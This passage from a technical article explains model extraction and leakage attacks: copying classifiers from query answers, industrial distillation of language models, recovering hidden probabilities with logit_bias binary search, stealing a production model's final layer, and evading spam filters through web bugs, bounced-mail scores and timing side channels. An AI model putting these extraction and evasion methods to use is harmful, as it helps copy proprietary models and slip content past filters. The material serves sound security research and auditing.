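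For two classes, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries, fifty times as many as solving the equations. It beat adaptive retraining when the observer could make enough queries to run a line search for every feature, but adaptive retraining did better with few queries. Adaptive retraining also worked when the service converted categories into numbers itself, which prevents the observer from adjusting those features gradually. With several classes, adaptive retraining was the best of the methods tested, and line searches did no better than random inputs, possibly because the observer had to divide the searches among several boundaries.

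Neural networks were the exception, because searching for the boundary gave little advantage over choosing inputs at random at the budgets tested. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network with a larger budget would be cheaper for a customer than paying for predictions. Removing probabilities therefore made copying slower for simple classifiers and may have made it uneconomic for more complex ones. Tramèr and colleagues did not test decision trees with labels only.

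Rounding the probabilities is a milder defence. Amazon returned 16 significant digits and BigML five decimal places. For logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five places had no effect on the copies. Rounding to two or three places made them worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. For two classification trees, including the one for important e-mail, the copies were unaffected until the researchers rounded to two places, but rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on the other trees.

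The worked example shows why rounding does little to protect a logistic regression model from being copied. If the service rounds its answers to 0.15, 0.29 and 0.73, the same calculation gives weights of 0.42 and 0.91 and a constant of −3.06, all close to the true values. The errors are small because the three probabilities are not extreme. A rounded answer of 0.50 places the log-odds within a range 0.04 wide, whereas for 0.99 the range runs from about 4.2 to 5.3. An observer can reduce the errors by favouring inputs that get mid-range probabilities, and by submitting more than d + 1 inputs so that the rounding errors partly cancel out.

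Small errors still matter to someone who wants the exact boundary. For a document with five mentions of "supplier" and two of "terminate", the original model gives a probability of 0.690, and the copy made from rounded answers gives 0.701. If the operator's threshold is 0.7, the copy accepts a document that the original rejects.

### Recovering parameters and imitating behaviour

Model extraction can aim to recover a model's exact parameters, as in solving for the weights of a logistic regression, or to reproduce its behaviour, as in training a copy on the labels it returns. Zhao and colleagues draw this distinction in their survey of research up to 2025. Some attackers also want the model's architecture or its training data.

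Equation solving recovers a model's exact parameters with the fewest queries. Zhao and colleagues put the number at one to four per parameter for linear models, but the observer must know the type of model and see numerical outputs. The methods that Ito and colleagues examined for neural networks also aim to recover exact parameters.

Imitation requires less knowledge of the model. The observer collects answers and trains a substitute on them, usually one with at least as much capacity as the original probably has. The difficulty is finding suitable inputs. Zhao and colleagues report that copies are usually most faithful when the observer has data like the original training data. Unrelated data can work but often takes more queries. Without data, the observer has to generate artificial inputs, which needs more computing power and may give a poorer copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model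 Era* (2026) also distinguishes copying with data from copying without it, so this distinction remains a standard way to describe the field.

Knowing the type of model still helps a lot. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression with 530 parameters perfectly using 530 queries. When they pretended not to know its type and trained a large neural network as the copy, they used ten times as many queries and reached 99.5 per cent agreement. An observer who doesn't know the architecture can try to identify it by training a second model to recognise it from the system's answers, but Zhao and colleagues say this typically takes 40 days of computing on a graphics processor.

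Some systems also explain their decisions, and an observer can use the explanations to make a better copy with fewer queries. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome, which gives information about where the decision boundary lies. The remaining methods in the survey need access that a customer rarely has, such as measurements of the hardware's power consumption or the gradients (how a model's error changes as its parameters change) that participants exchange when they train a model together. Some methods, however, estimate gradients from ordinary queries.

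The algebra behind the 2016 attack remains valid, and Zhao and colleagues still regard equation solving as a serious threat to logistic regressions and support vector machines. They also confirm that equation solving becomes increasingly difficult for deep neural networks. The query counts and prices from 2016 are for small models and shouldn't be applied to a review tool built on a large language model.

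### Copying language models on an industrial scale

The copying of large language models that companies now report is imitation, usually by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can use it too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

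That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, close to the 650 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy the digits classifier perfectly. A query limit per account that would barely slow ordinary customers could therefore still let someone copy a small classifier, while imitating a language model takes thousands of accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations against six companies, including these three, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI, describes an attempt that began in July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempt involved 16,000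 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. It also reports that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

The AI companies are describing attacks on their own products by competitors, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence about the attacks or the defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have led to attackers taking 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 to 0.2 per cent between two versions of its Astra model.

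These campaigns targeted skills such as coding and reasoning, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone recovered a model's parameters or looked for a threshold. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade material against a written rubric, which would let DeepSeek train its own model on the grades. A language model that reviews documents by scoring them against written instructions does much the same job, so someone with access to its scores could train an imitation in the same way. The imitation might go out of date quickly, however. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

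### Good copies with misplaced thresholds

Copying a classifier's scores does not reveal the operator's threshold. A company might buy probabilities from a prediction service and choose to act on documents that score 0.7 or above. An observer who has copied the classifier still has to see some of the company's decisions to find that threshold, but knows every document's score in advance, which removes the main obstacle to binary search.

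An observer who copied the classifier from decisions alone runs into the identification problem again, because the threshold is mixed up with the constant. For a logistic regression with threshold t,

p ≥ t exactly when w·x + β − ln(t / (1 − t)) ≥ 0.

In the supply-contract example, a constant of −3 with a threshold of 0.7 gives the same decisions as a constant of −3.847 with a threshold of 0.5.

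Most copies of complex models also get some documents wrong, and the usual measure of their quality can hide errors at the boundary. This measure is fidelity, the copy's agreement with the original on the same test inputs. Zhao and colleagues say it captures how precisely a copy reproduces the decision boundaries, but that is true only if enough of the test inputs lie near the boundary. In the invented collection of 10,000 documents described earlier, a cutoff of 3 selects 1,000 documents and a cutoff of 4 selects 400 of them. A copy that ranks every document correctly but uses a cutoff of 4 instead of 3 would disagree with the original on 600 documents. Its agreement would be 94 per cent, while a copy that rejected everything would score 90 per cent. The first copy's recall would be only 36 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the original.

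The 2016 experiments show signs of the same problem. When Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with several classes from labels alone, the copies made fewer errors on realistic records than on random inputs. They suggest that most of the realistic records were far from the boundaries, where even a rough copy gets the answer right. With the BigML spam filter, the copy did worse on realistic records. A copy made without using incomplete queries agreed with the original on 100 per cent of random inputs, to two decimal places, but on only 87.2 per cent of realistic ones. The random inputs probably did not reach the parts of the tree that sort actual e-mail. An agreement figure therefore means little without a description of the documents used to measure it.

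An exact solution avoids this difficulty. Three documents determine the supply-contract classifier everywhere, including at its boundary, because the observer knows the form of the equation. A flexible model trained on examples has no such formula, so it has to learn the boundary from documents close to it. Adaptive retraining searches for those documents using the copy's estimate of the boundary, so it may miss stretches where that estimate is poor. To check the result, an observer would need new decisions on documents near the estimated threshold, and would have to report agreement on those separately from agreement on the easy cases.

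The accuracy an observer needs depends on the purpose. Tramèr and colleagues describe parallel work by Papernot and colleagues in which substitutes that agreed with the original model only about 80 per cent of the time could still produce inputs that fooled it. Someone trying to evade a filter can allow for the copy's mistakes by aiming well past the boundary, but an auditor who wants to know whether an operator set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7 needs a copy that is accurate near the boundary.

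## Recovering hidden probabilities from language models

In many reviews, a language model now answers a yes-or-no question about each document, such as whether an e-mail falls within a request for production. The model computes a probability for each answer, but the review software usually shows only the answer. Some providers let customers adjust how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Anyone who can use that setting can work out the hidden probability from the answers alone, without copying the model.

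### A constant that moves the threshold

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If "yes" and "no" are the only realistic answers and their logits are z₁ and z₀, the probability of yes is

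p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)),

and its log-odds are simply the difference between the logits:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = z₁ − z₀.

Under greedy decoding, the model always returns the token with the largest logit, so it answers yes when p is at least 0.5. An observer who knows that a product works this way already knows its threshold on the model's own scale. Observers rarely know this about other classifiers.

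The logit_bias setting adds a constant to the logit of any token the customer names, before the model picks one. OpenAI allows values from −100, which almost always blocks the token, to 100, which practically forces it. To move the threshold from 0.5 to t, the observer adds

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

to the logit for "yes". The model now answers yes exactly when z₁ + b ≥ z₀, which means that z₁ − z₀ ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)). The left side is the log-odds of p and the right side is the log-odds of t. Log-odds always rise with probability, so the model answers yes exactly when p ≥ t.

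For t = 0.8, the odds are four to one and the bias b is −ln 4, or about −1.39. An e-mail with a hidden probability of 0.83 has log-odds of 1.59. The bias reduces this to 0.20, which is positive, so the answer is yes. For an e-mail with a hidden probability of 0.75, the bias reduces the log-odds from 1.10 to −0.29, so the answer is no.

Plaud and colleagues call this one-bit threshold access, because the observer chooses a threshold for a document and learns only whether the hidden probability reaches it. They also add 50 to the logits of both answers, so that the model is extremely unlikely to respond with any other token. This leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged.

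### Searching for one probability

An observer who can ask about the same document repeatedly can find its hidden probability by binary search. The table continues the example of the e-mail whose hidden probability is 0.83.

| Threshold tested | Bias on "yes" | Answer | Probability must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.39 | Yes | 0.8 and 1 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | No | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| 0.85 | −1.73 | No | 0.8 and 0.85 |
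| 0.825 | −1.55 | Yes | 0.825 and 0.85 |
| 0.8375 | −1.64 | No | 0.825 and 0.8375 |

Four more questions would narrow the interval to less than 0.001. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) proposed the same kind of search for interfaces that hide most of a model's probabilities. For each word, the observer finds the smallest bias that makes that word the most likely. The searches for different words are independent, so they can run at the same time.

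### One layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the bias setting to recover the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling. This layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to produce the logits. The length of that list, the hidden dimension, is a few thousand at most in the open models they studied, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways. The researchers collected logits for many random prompts and checked when new sets became weighted sums of earlier ones. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, this happened after 2,048 prompts, which equals its hidden dimension.

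The same data also reveal the matrix, except for a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. To get the logits efficiently, Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's interface, which returned the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities. In each query, they added a large bias to four chosen tokens, which put them in the top five with a reference token and revealed their four logits relative to it.

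| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiments and confirmed all five dimensions, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

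OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned, which blocked the more efficient method but still allowed binary search. In the researchers' tests, a basic version took ten queries per logit. Adjusting many tokens at once reduced that to 3.7 and gave more precise results, because the winning token's biased logit must be at least as large as every other token's. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, because each answer compares only two tokens. But someone studying a review needs only one logit difference per document, whereas Carlini and colleagues needed thousands of logits for each prompt.

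One defence they suggested was for providers to replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. This would also stop the threshold questions, because customers could remove an answer but could no longer shift the balance between two answers by a chosen amount.

### Where the setting is still available

OpenAI's help pages still documented logit_bias in July 2026, but the examples used gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering, are more restricted. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both logit_bias and log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in August 2025. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer reported losing log probabilities, and with them a way to score confidence, after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

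Some models still return log probabilities directly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. An observer can often read the probabilities of yes and no from such a model without searching. Weights & Biases, another provider, listed both settings in its interface in May 2026. A documented setting may have no effect on a particular model, so an observer would need to test it first, for example by checking that a bias of 100 forces an absurd answer.

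Operators who run open models on their own machines can keep the setting. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used it in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for running such models, and recovered slightly more information than Carlini and colleagues had. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so in exact arithmetic biased questions can't detect the constant. But computers round numbers, and the spacing between the numbers they can store doubles at each power of two. The same biases can therefore produce a tie for the highest logit in one set but not in another set where every logit is lower by the same constant.

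Chen and Gong prove that, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, 52 questions are enough to recover two original logits exactly. An extended version of the method worked on all 128 test inputs in each program. The constant cancels out for a yes-or-no question, so this leak helps someone copy the final layer but doesn't help them find p.

### Calibration from one question per document

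Finding the model's probabilities for 10,000 documents takes 90,000 calls, at nine questions per document. An auditor who only wants to know whether the probabilities are trustworthy needs 10,000 calls with the method of Plaud and colleagues. That method requires the correct answer for every document, so in a review, people have to code them all.

Let S be a document's hidden probability, and let Y be 1 if the document is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Let c(s) be the share of documents with S = s that are relevant. The true calibration error is the average of |c(S) − S| over all documents. An evaluator with full access to the scores would sort the documents into M score ranges and compare the predicted and actual numbers of relevant documents in each range.

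One threshold question can't place a document between 0.8 and 0.9. But the share of documents in that range equals the share that reach 0.8 minus the share that reach 0.9, and different documents can supply the two figures. Plaud and colleagues therefore split N documents at random into M groups and test each group at one threshold. For the range from t₁ to t₂, with midpoint a, they calculate

Δ = mean of (Y − a)·Q(t₁) in the first group − mean of (Y − a)·Q(t₂) in the second,

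where Q(t) is 1 if the model answers yes at threshold t and 0 if it answers no. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of Δ over all the ranges.

Suppose each group has 1,000 documents. At a threshold of 0.8, the model answers yes for 300 documents in one group, of which 240 are relevant. At 0.9, it answers yes for 200 in another group, of which 170 are relevant. With a midpoint of 0.85, the first mean is (240 − 255)/1,000 = −0.015 and the second is (170 − 170)/1,000 = 0, so Δ is −0.015. From these counts, we can estimate that about 100 documents per thousand have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and that 70 of them are relevant. If the model's probabilities were accurate, about 85 would be. The negative sign of Δ indicates this overconfidence.

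This economy makes the estimate noisier. Plaud and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most

C × (M³/N + 1/M²),

where C is a constant, provided that c(s) doesn't change too abruptly. The first term is large when there are many groups, because each then has few documents and the noise adds up across the ranges. The second comes from using midpoints and from positive and negative errors cancelling within a range. The best balance has M growing in proportion to N^(1/5), which gives a bound of order N^(−2/5). With visible scores, the corresponding bound is of order N^(−2/3). Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 316 times as many documents with one-bit access and about 32 times as many with full scores.

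These are upper limits, and nobody has shown whether a better one-bit method exists. In simulation, the squared error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate when the scores were perfectly calibrated, and faster when they were overconfident.

### Prediction quality from random thresholds

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions. If a tenth of a collection is relevant, a model that gives every document a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The Brier score, the average of (S − Y)², detects this problem, and Plaud and colleagues can estimate it without bias from one question per document.

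They draw a threshold T at random between 0 and 1 for each document. A relevant document that gets a no adds 2(1 − T) to the estimate, an irrelevant document that gets a yes adds 2T, and a correct answer adds nothing. For example, a relevant document with S = 0.8 has a true contribution of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. It gets a no only when T is above 0.8, which happens a fifth of the time, and it then adds 0.2 on average. Its expected contribution to the estimate is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the same as its true contribution.

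The random thresholds add at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate, whatever the distribution of scores. For 1,000 documents, that is an extra standard deviation of at most about 0.018.

Log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, has no such limit. A relevant document with a hidden probability near zero can add enormous variance. Plaud and colleagues reduce this variance by drawing more thresholds close to 0 and 1, where confident mistakes occur.

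The same answers can also help correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling multiplies every log-odds value by one constant, chosen to minimise log-loss on labelled examples. Plaud and colleagues construct a one-bit version of this loss that has the correct expected value for every constant, so the evaluator can fit the constant without further calls. They support the method with experiments but don't prove that the fitted constant converges to the best one.

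### Tests on four models

Plaud and colleagues tested their methods on four open models. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they turned into 56,168 true-or-false questions. They sent 4,000 biased queries to the models, and every answer matched the one calculated from the logits. For the main experiments, they computed the answers from the logits to save processing time.

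The table compares the one-bit estimate with binary search and with asking the model to state its confidence. The errors are typical (root mean squared) differences from the calibration error calculated with full scores, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error with full scores | One-bit, 1 call | Stated confidence, 1 call | Binary search, 4 calls | Binary search, 8 calls |
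|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | BoolQ | 21.8 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BoolQ | 11.4 | 1.8 | 20.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BoolQ | 26.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BoolQ | 34.6 | 5.7 | 14.3 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 13.1 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.4 | <0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 6.0 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | MMLU | 14.5 | 0.1 | 29.8 | 2.1 | <0.1 |
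| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 19.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | <0.1 |

The one-bit method had the lowest error of any single-call method in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so even a crude guess comes close. Binary search did better than the one-bit method in five cases with four calls per question and in all eight with eight calls, but the one-bit method needs only one call per question.

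For the Brier score, the typical error was below 0.007 in every case. For log-loss on BoolQ with Qwen, the typical error was about 1.15 with evenly spread thresholds and 0.26 with thresholds concentrated near the ends. With 1,024 original questions for calibration, temperature scaling from one call per example achieved over 98 per cent of the average improvement available with full scores. Binary search needed five or six calls per example to match this.

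None of these questions required a model to judge a long business document against a request for production, so the error figures may not carry over to a review. An incidental finding about answer labels probably does carry over. The models answered A or B, and swapping which letter meant "true" changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama. Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random to even this out. A review that always used the same letters would build the bias into its scores, and some documents could fall on the other side of the threshold only because of how the operator formatted the question.

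### When the product does not pass the setting on

In all these experiments, the observer keeps the document fixed and moves the threshold to learn about the document's score. An outsider to a review product can't move the threshold, so they have to learn about it by changing the document.

The user of a review product usually doesn't query the model directly. The vendor's software writes the instructions, calls the model and returns a decision or a rating category. If the software doesn't give the user access to the bias setting, every question uses the same threshold. With greedy decoding, resubmitting a document normally gives the same answer. An auditor with labelled documents could still measure precision and recall at that threshold, but couldn't tell whether a document passed with a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

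Some products might instead choose answers at random according to the model's probabilities. The user could then submit a hundred times the e-mail that has a probability of 0.83, and expect about 83 yeses, with a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Plaud and colleagues used repeated sampling as another comparison method. Repeated sampling works only if the product shows each raw answer and does not adjust the model's probabilities.

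An outsider who knew the product's model and its exact instructions could run the model with those instructions, using the bias setting if the model accepts it, to find the probability for any document they chose. As with a copied classifier, a few of the product's decisions would then locate the vendor's threshold. But the vendor can keep the instructions secret, and the letter-swapping result shows that even a small difference in wording could change the probabilities a lot. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies how to recover hidden instructions, but its method uses probabilities that the model produces while following those instructions, and a product that returns only decisions doesn't provide them.

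A vendor could solve the auditor's problem without revealing the model or the instructions. The auditor would choose one threshold for each labelled document, and the vendor would return only yes or no. Without that cooperation, the auditor has to edit documents until the decision changes, as the spammer did.

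## Leaks through e-mail headers, remote images and response times

Lowd and Meek's spammer received accept-or-reject answers, and Tramèr and colleagues received probabilities. Many outsiders get neither, because a filter can discard a message without telling the sender. They may still learn something from a side channel, such as an image that the recipient's mail program downloads, a header in a returned message or the time a decision takes.

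### A picture on the sender's server

An e-mail can include a picture that is stored on the sender's web server. When the recipient opens the message, their mail program requests the picture, and the sender sees the request. If every message has a different picture address, the sender also knows which message the recipient opened. Spam researchers call such a picture a web bug.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks on POPFile, a spam filter he had written. He presented the attacks at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message and received no feedback. The filter let through only 0.04 per cent of these messages. In the second, he added random words and a web bug. Whenever the web bug showed that a message had arrived, he trained a second filter on the random words in it. After sending 10,000 messages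 to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

Two years earlier, the programmer Paul Graham had argued that spammers couldn't find such words. The words that best identify legitimate mail are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ for each recipient and are unknown to strangers. Graham-Cumming's second attack avoided this problem by testing words instead of guessing them.

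A web bug gives less information than label-only access. A request for the picture means that the filter accepted the message, but the absence of a request could mean that the filter blocked it, that the recipient deleted it unopened or that their mail program doesn't load pictures. Suppose a recipient opens a quarter of the spam that reaches them, chosen at random. If the filter accepts ten copies of a message, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the sender receives no request.

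Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and disabling remote images stops it. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed Microsoft's decision to block pictures from unknown senders in Outlook Express, the mail program in Windows XP. Graham-Cumming also listed other kinds of feedback that operators should cut off, including non-delivery reports, which mail servers send when they can't deliver a message. In 2019, researchers showed that these reports could disclose much more than whether a message was delivered.

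### Proofpoint's scores in returned mail

Proofpoint Email Protection is a commercial product that filters a company's mail before it reaches the company's mail server. It recorded details of its spam analysis, including numerical scores, in a header, a line of technical information that travels with an e-mail but that mail programs usually hide. Customers mainly used this header to see how the product had scored a message.

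Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could get the scores. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address and the customer hadn't set the product to check addresses, Proofpoint scored the message, added the header and passed the message on. The customer's mail server then returned a bounce message that included Proofpoint's header, so the sender received the score for their own message.

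*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) contains collections of scored messages and the code for training a copy of the scoring model on them. Pearce and Landers had presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference. In March 2020, MITRE published the finding in its CVE list of known security flaws as CVE-2019-20634.

Unlike Lowd and Meek's spammer, an observer who sees scores doesn't need messages close to the threshold. If adding a word changes the score from 0.40 to 0.43, the observer learns something about that word even though the decision stays the same. According to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, Proofpoint scored each word and treated an e-mail as spam if its total was too low. A copy of such a model shows which words help or harm a message and roughly by how much.

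The published accounts differ on what this allowed the researchers to do. AVID says they used what they had learned to bypass the live system. In its record, MITRE says only that an attacker could write e-mails that receive better scores, with the goal of delivering malicious mail. A better score doesn't guarantee delivery, and much of Proofpoint's reply concerns this difference.

The scores of the bounced messages could also have revealed something about the threshold, but only if the filter compared those same scores with it, and Proofpoint says it did not. If a customer set the product to block spam, any message that bounced from the customer's own server must already have passed the filter. An observer could therefore have looked for the worst score among those messages. Suppose that a higher score means more likely spam, that the threshold is 0.7, and that 99 bounced messages have scores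 spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. The highest score would on average be 0.693.

### What Proofpoint's reply answers

The score that the researchers copied, "mlxlogscore", was an interim value in a spam detection engine called MLX. Proofpoint says the product did not use this value directly to block spam. If so, a perfect copy of the score would not reveal the blocking threshold. For example, a filter might average the scores of two engines and block a message if the average is at least 0.7. It would pass a message with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 but block one with scores of 0.65 and 0.95. The first engine gave the blocked message a lower score, so no cutoff on that engine's score could reproduce both decisions.

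This point only narrows MITRE's finding, because an interim score that was "not used directly" could still have influenced the decision indirectly. In the example, anyone who lowers the first engine's score also lowers the average, so a copy of that engine is still useful to them.

Proofpoint also says that the attack assumes its spam rules stay the same, when it updates them every five minutes. But Proofpoint doesn't say how much these updates change the scores. A new rule against one morning's spam might leave the effect of most words unchanged. Proofpoint could have tested how quickly a copy goes out of date by rescoring an old set of messages after a day, a week and a month, but its reply includes no such test. Until customers stopped the bounces, an observer could also have collected fresh scores and retrained the copy. Frequent updates therefore limit how long a copy stays accurate,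 but they don't show that the researchers' copy was inaccurate.

Proofpoint's newer engine is a better argument. The company says that the vast majority of its customers also use this engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service (SCSS), which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Bounces come from addresses that belong to nobody, so they can't show how such an engine would treat mail to a particular employee. That is a good reason to doubt that a copy made from bounces could predict the final decision for those customers, but it doesn't apply to customers who relied on MLX alone. POPFile also learned from each user's own mail, yet Graham-Cumming got past it with feedback from one user. Scoring per recipient makes it harder to use one copy against everybody, but a patient attacker could still target one person.

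Two changes to the product's settings deal with the leak itself. Proofpoint recommends recipient verification, which stops the product from passing on messages to addresses that don't exist, so the customer's server never returns them with scores attached. Customers can also stop the product from adding the header, which Proofpoint calls optional. This is more thorough because it also removes the scores from delivered mail, where anyone with an account at the company could read them. Proofpoint says that removing the header doesn't affect how well the product works, although customers lose a convenient way to check its scoring. Both changes are left to the customer, and neither affects scores that someone has already collected.

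Proofpoint adds that MLX detects only spam, not viruses or malware, and that its separate product for targeted attacks is unaffected. This limits the possible harm but does not rule out that outsiders could copy the score. The revised severity rating is low, at 3.7 out of 10. It assumes a difficult attack that causes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It therefore covers the disclosure of the scores, but not any unwanted mail that a copy might help to deliver. Proofpoint also gives a score of 3.5 that takes the current situation into account, and the codes behind it indicate that working attack code exists.

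### When doubtful documents take longer

Recipient verification would not hide how long a system takes to decide. Suppose a review product uses the two-threshold design that Muric and Minton analysed, but sends doubtful documents to a slower model before involving a person. Its thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7.

| Score from the fast model | Who decides | Possible decisions | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
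| Below 0.3 | Fast model | Reject | 0.4 seconds |
| At least 0.3 but below 0.7 | Slow model | Accept or reject | 1.0 second |
| 0.7 or above | Fast model | Accept | 0.4 seconds |

The delay lets an observer distinguish a document that scored 0.95 from one that scored 0.5 and that the slow model then accepted, even though the decision is the same. A quick acceptance means a score of at least 0.7, a quick rejection means a score below 0.3, and a slow answer means a score in the doubtful band between them. An observer who edits a document until its delay changes has found a point on the edge of that band, even if the decision never changes.

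Network delays make this harder to see. Let t₁ be the fast time, t₂ the slow time and σ the standard deviation of the random delay that the network adds. The observer subtracts the average network delay and calls a document slow if the remaining time is above the midpoint, here 0.7 seconds. If the random delays follow a bell curve and the observer averages n submissions of the same document, the chance of misreading it is

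Φ(−(t₂ − t₁)√n / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.3 seconds, a single reading is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. The table shows what repetition achieves. The third column gives the chance of getting every step right in a ten-step binary search for one edge of the band, assuming the observer knows each document's score. The last column supposes that only 5 per cent of documents are doubtful, and gives the share of documents called slow that really went to the slow model.

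| Submissions per document | Chance of misreading a document | Chance that all ten steps are right | Correct among documents called slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 79% | 69% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 99% | 97% |

Nine submissions per document are enough for a reliable search, which takes 90 submissions in all. But the number needed rises with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference in processing time. If the slow model took only 0.06 seconds longer than the fast one, the same reliability would take 900 submissions per document.

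Averaging response times removes only random errors. A document may still take longer because it is long or because the model writes a longer explanation, however certain the classification is. Some services also store results and return them faster when a document is resubmitted, and an observer could mistake that speed for a sign of confidence.

If a person reviews the doubtful documents, the difference in response time may be hours instead of fractions of a second, so network noise no longer matters. But a delayed document wasn't necessarily close to the threshold, because a company may also send reviewers a random sample of clear-cut documents to check the model, or files that the software couldn't read.

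### Measured delays in language models

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, studied services that spend less time on easy text. One common technique, speculative decoding, pairs a small, fast model with a large, slow one. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the two agree, the service can move on quickly. If they disagree, it has to return to the point of disagreement and continue from there. Carlini and Nasr approximate the time for a query x as

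T(x) ≈ t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × difficulty(x),

where difficulty is 0 for an easy query and 1 for a hard one. This is the same two-delay pattern as in the review example, except that the large model checks everything and the delays arise many times within one answer.

The differences were large enough to measure over the internet. In June 2023, GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones, such as counting from 1 to 100.

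Carlini and Nasr then tested what someone could learn by monitoring a user's encrypted connection, without being able to read the question or the answer. They first timed 500 of their own queries to learn the patterns for two requests, one for the first 50 numbers and one for 50 random numbers. With GPT-3.5, they could tell from the timing which request the user had made with 94.7 per cent accuracy. With Claude 3 Opus, the same method was only 60 per cent accurate, because the server sometimes sent several tokens together. The size of each packet showed how many tokens it contained, and correcting for this raised the accuracy to 100 per cent.

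Telling two known questions apart is easy. Using both timing and packet size on the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical questions from programming questions about 80 per cent of the time. They identified the user's language from a set of ten about half the time, whereas guessing would be right one time in ten.

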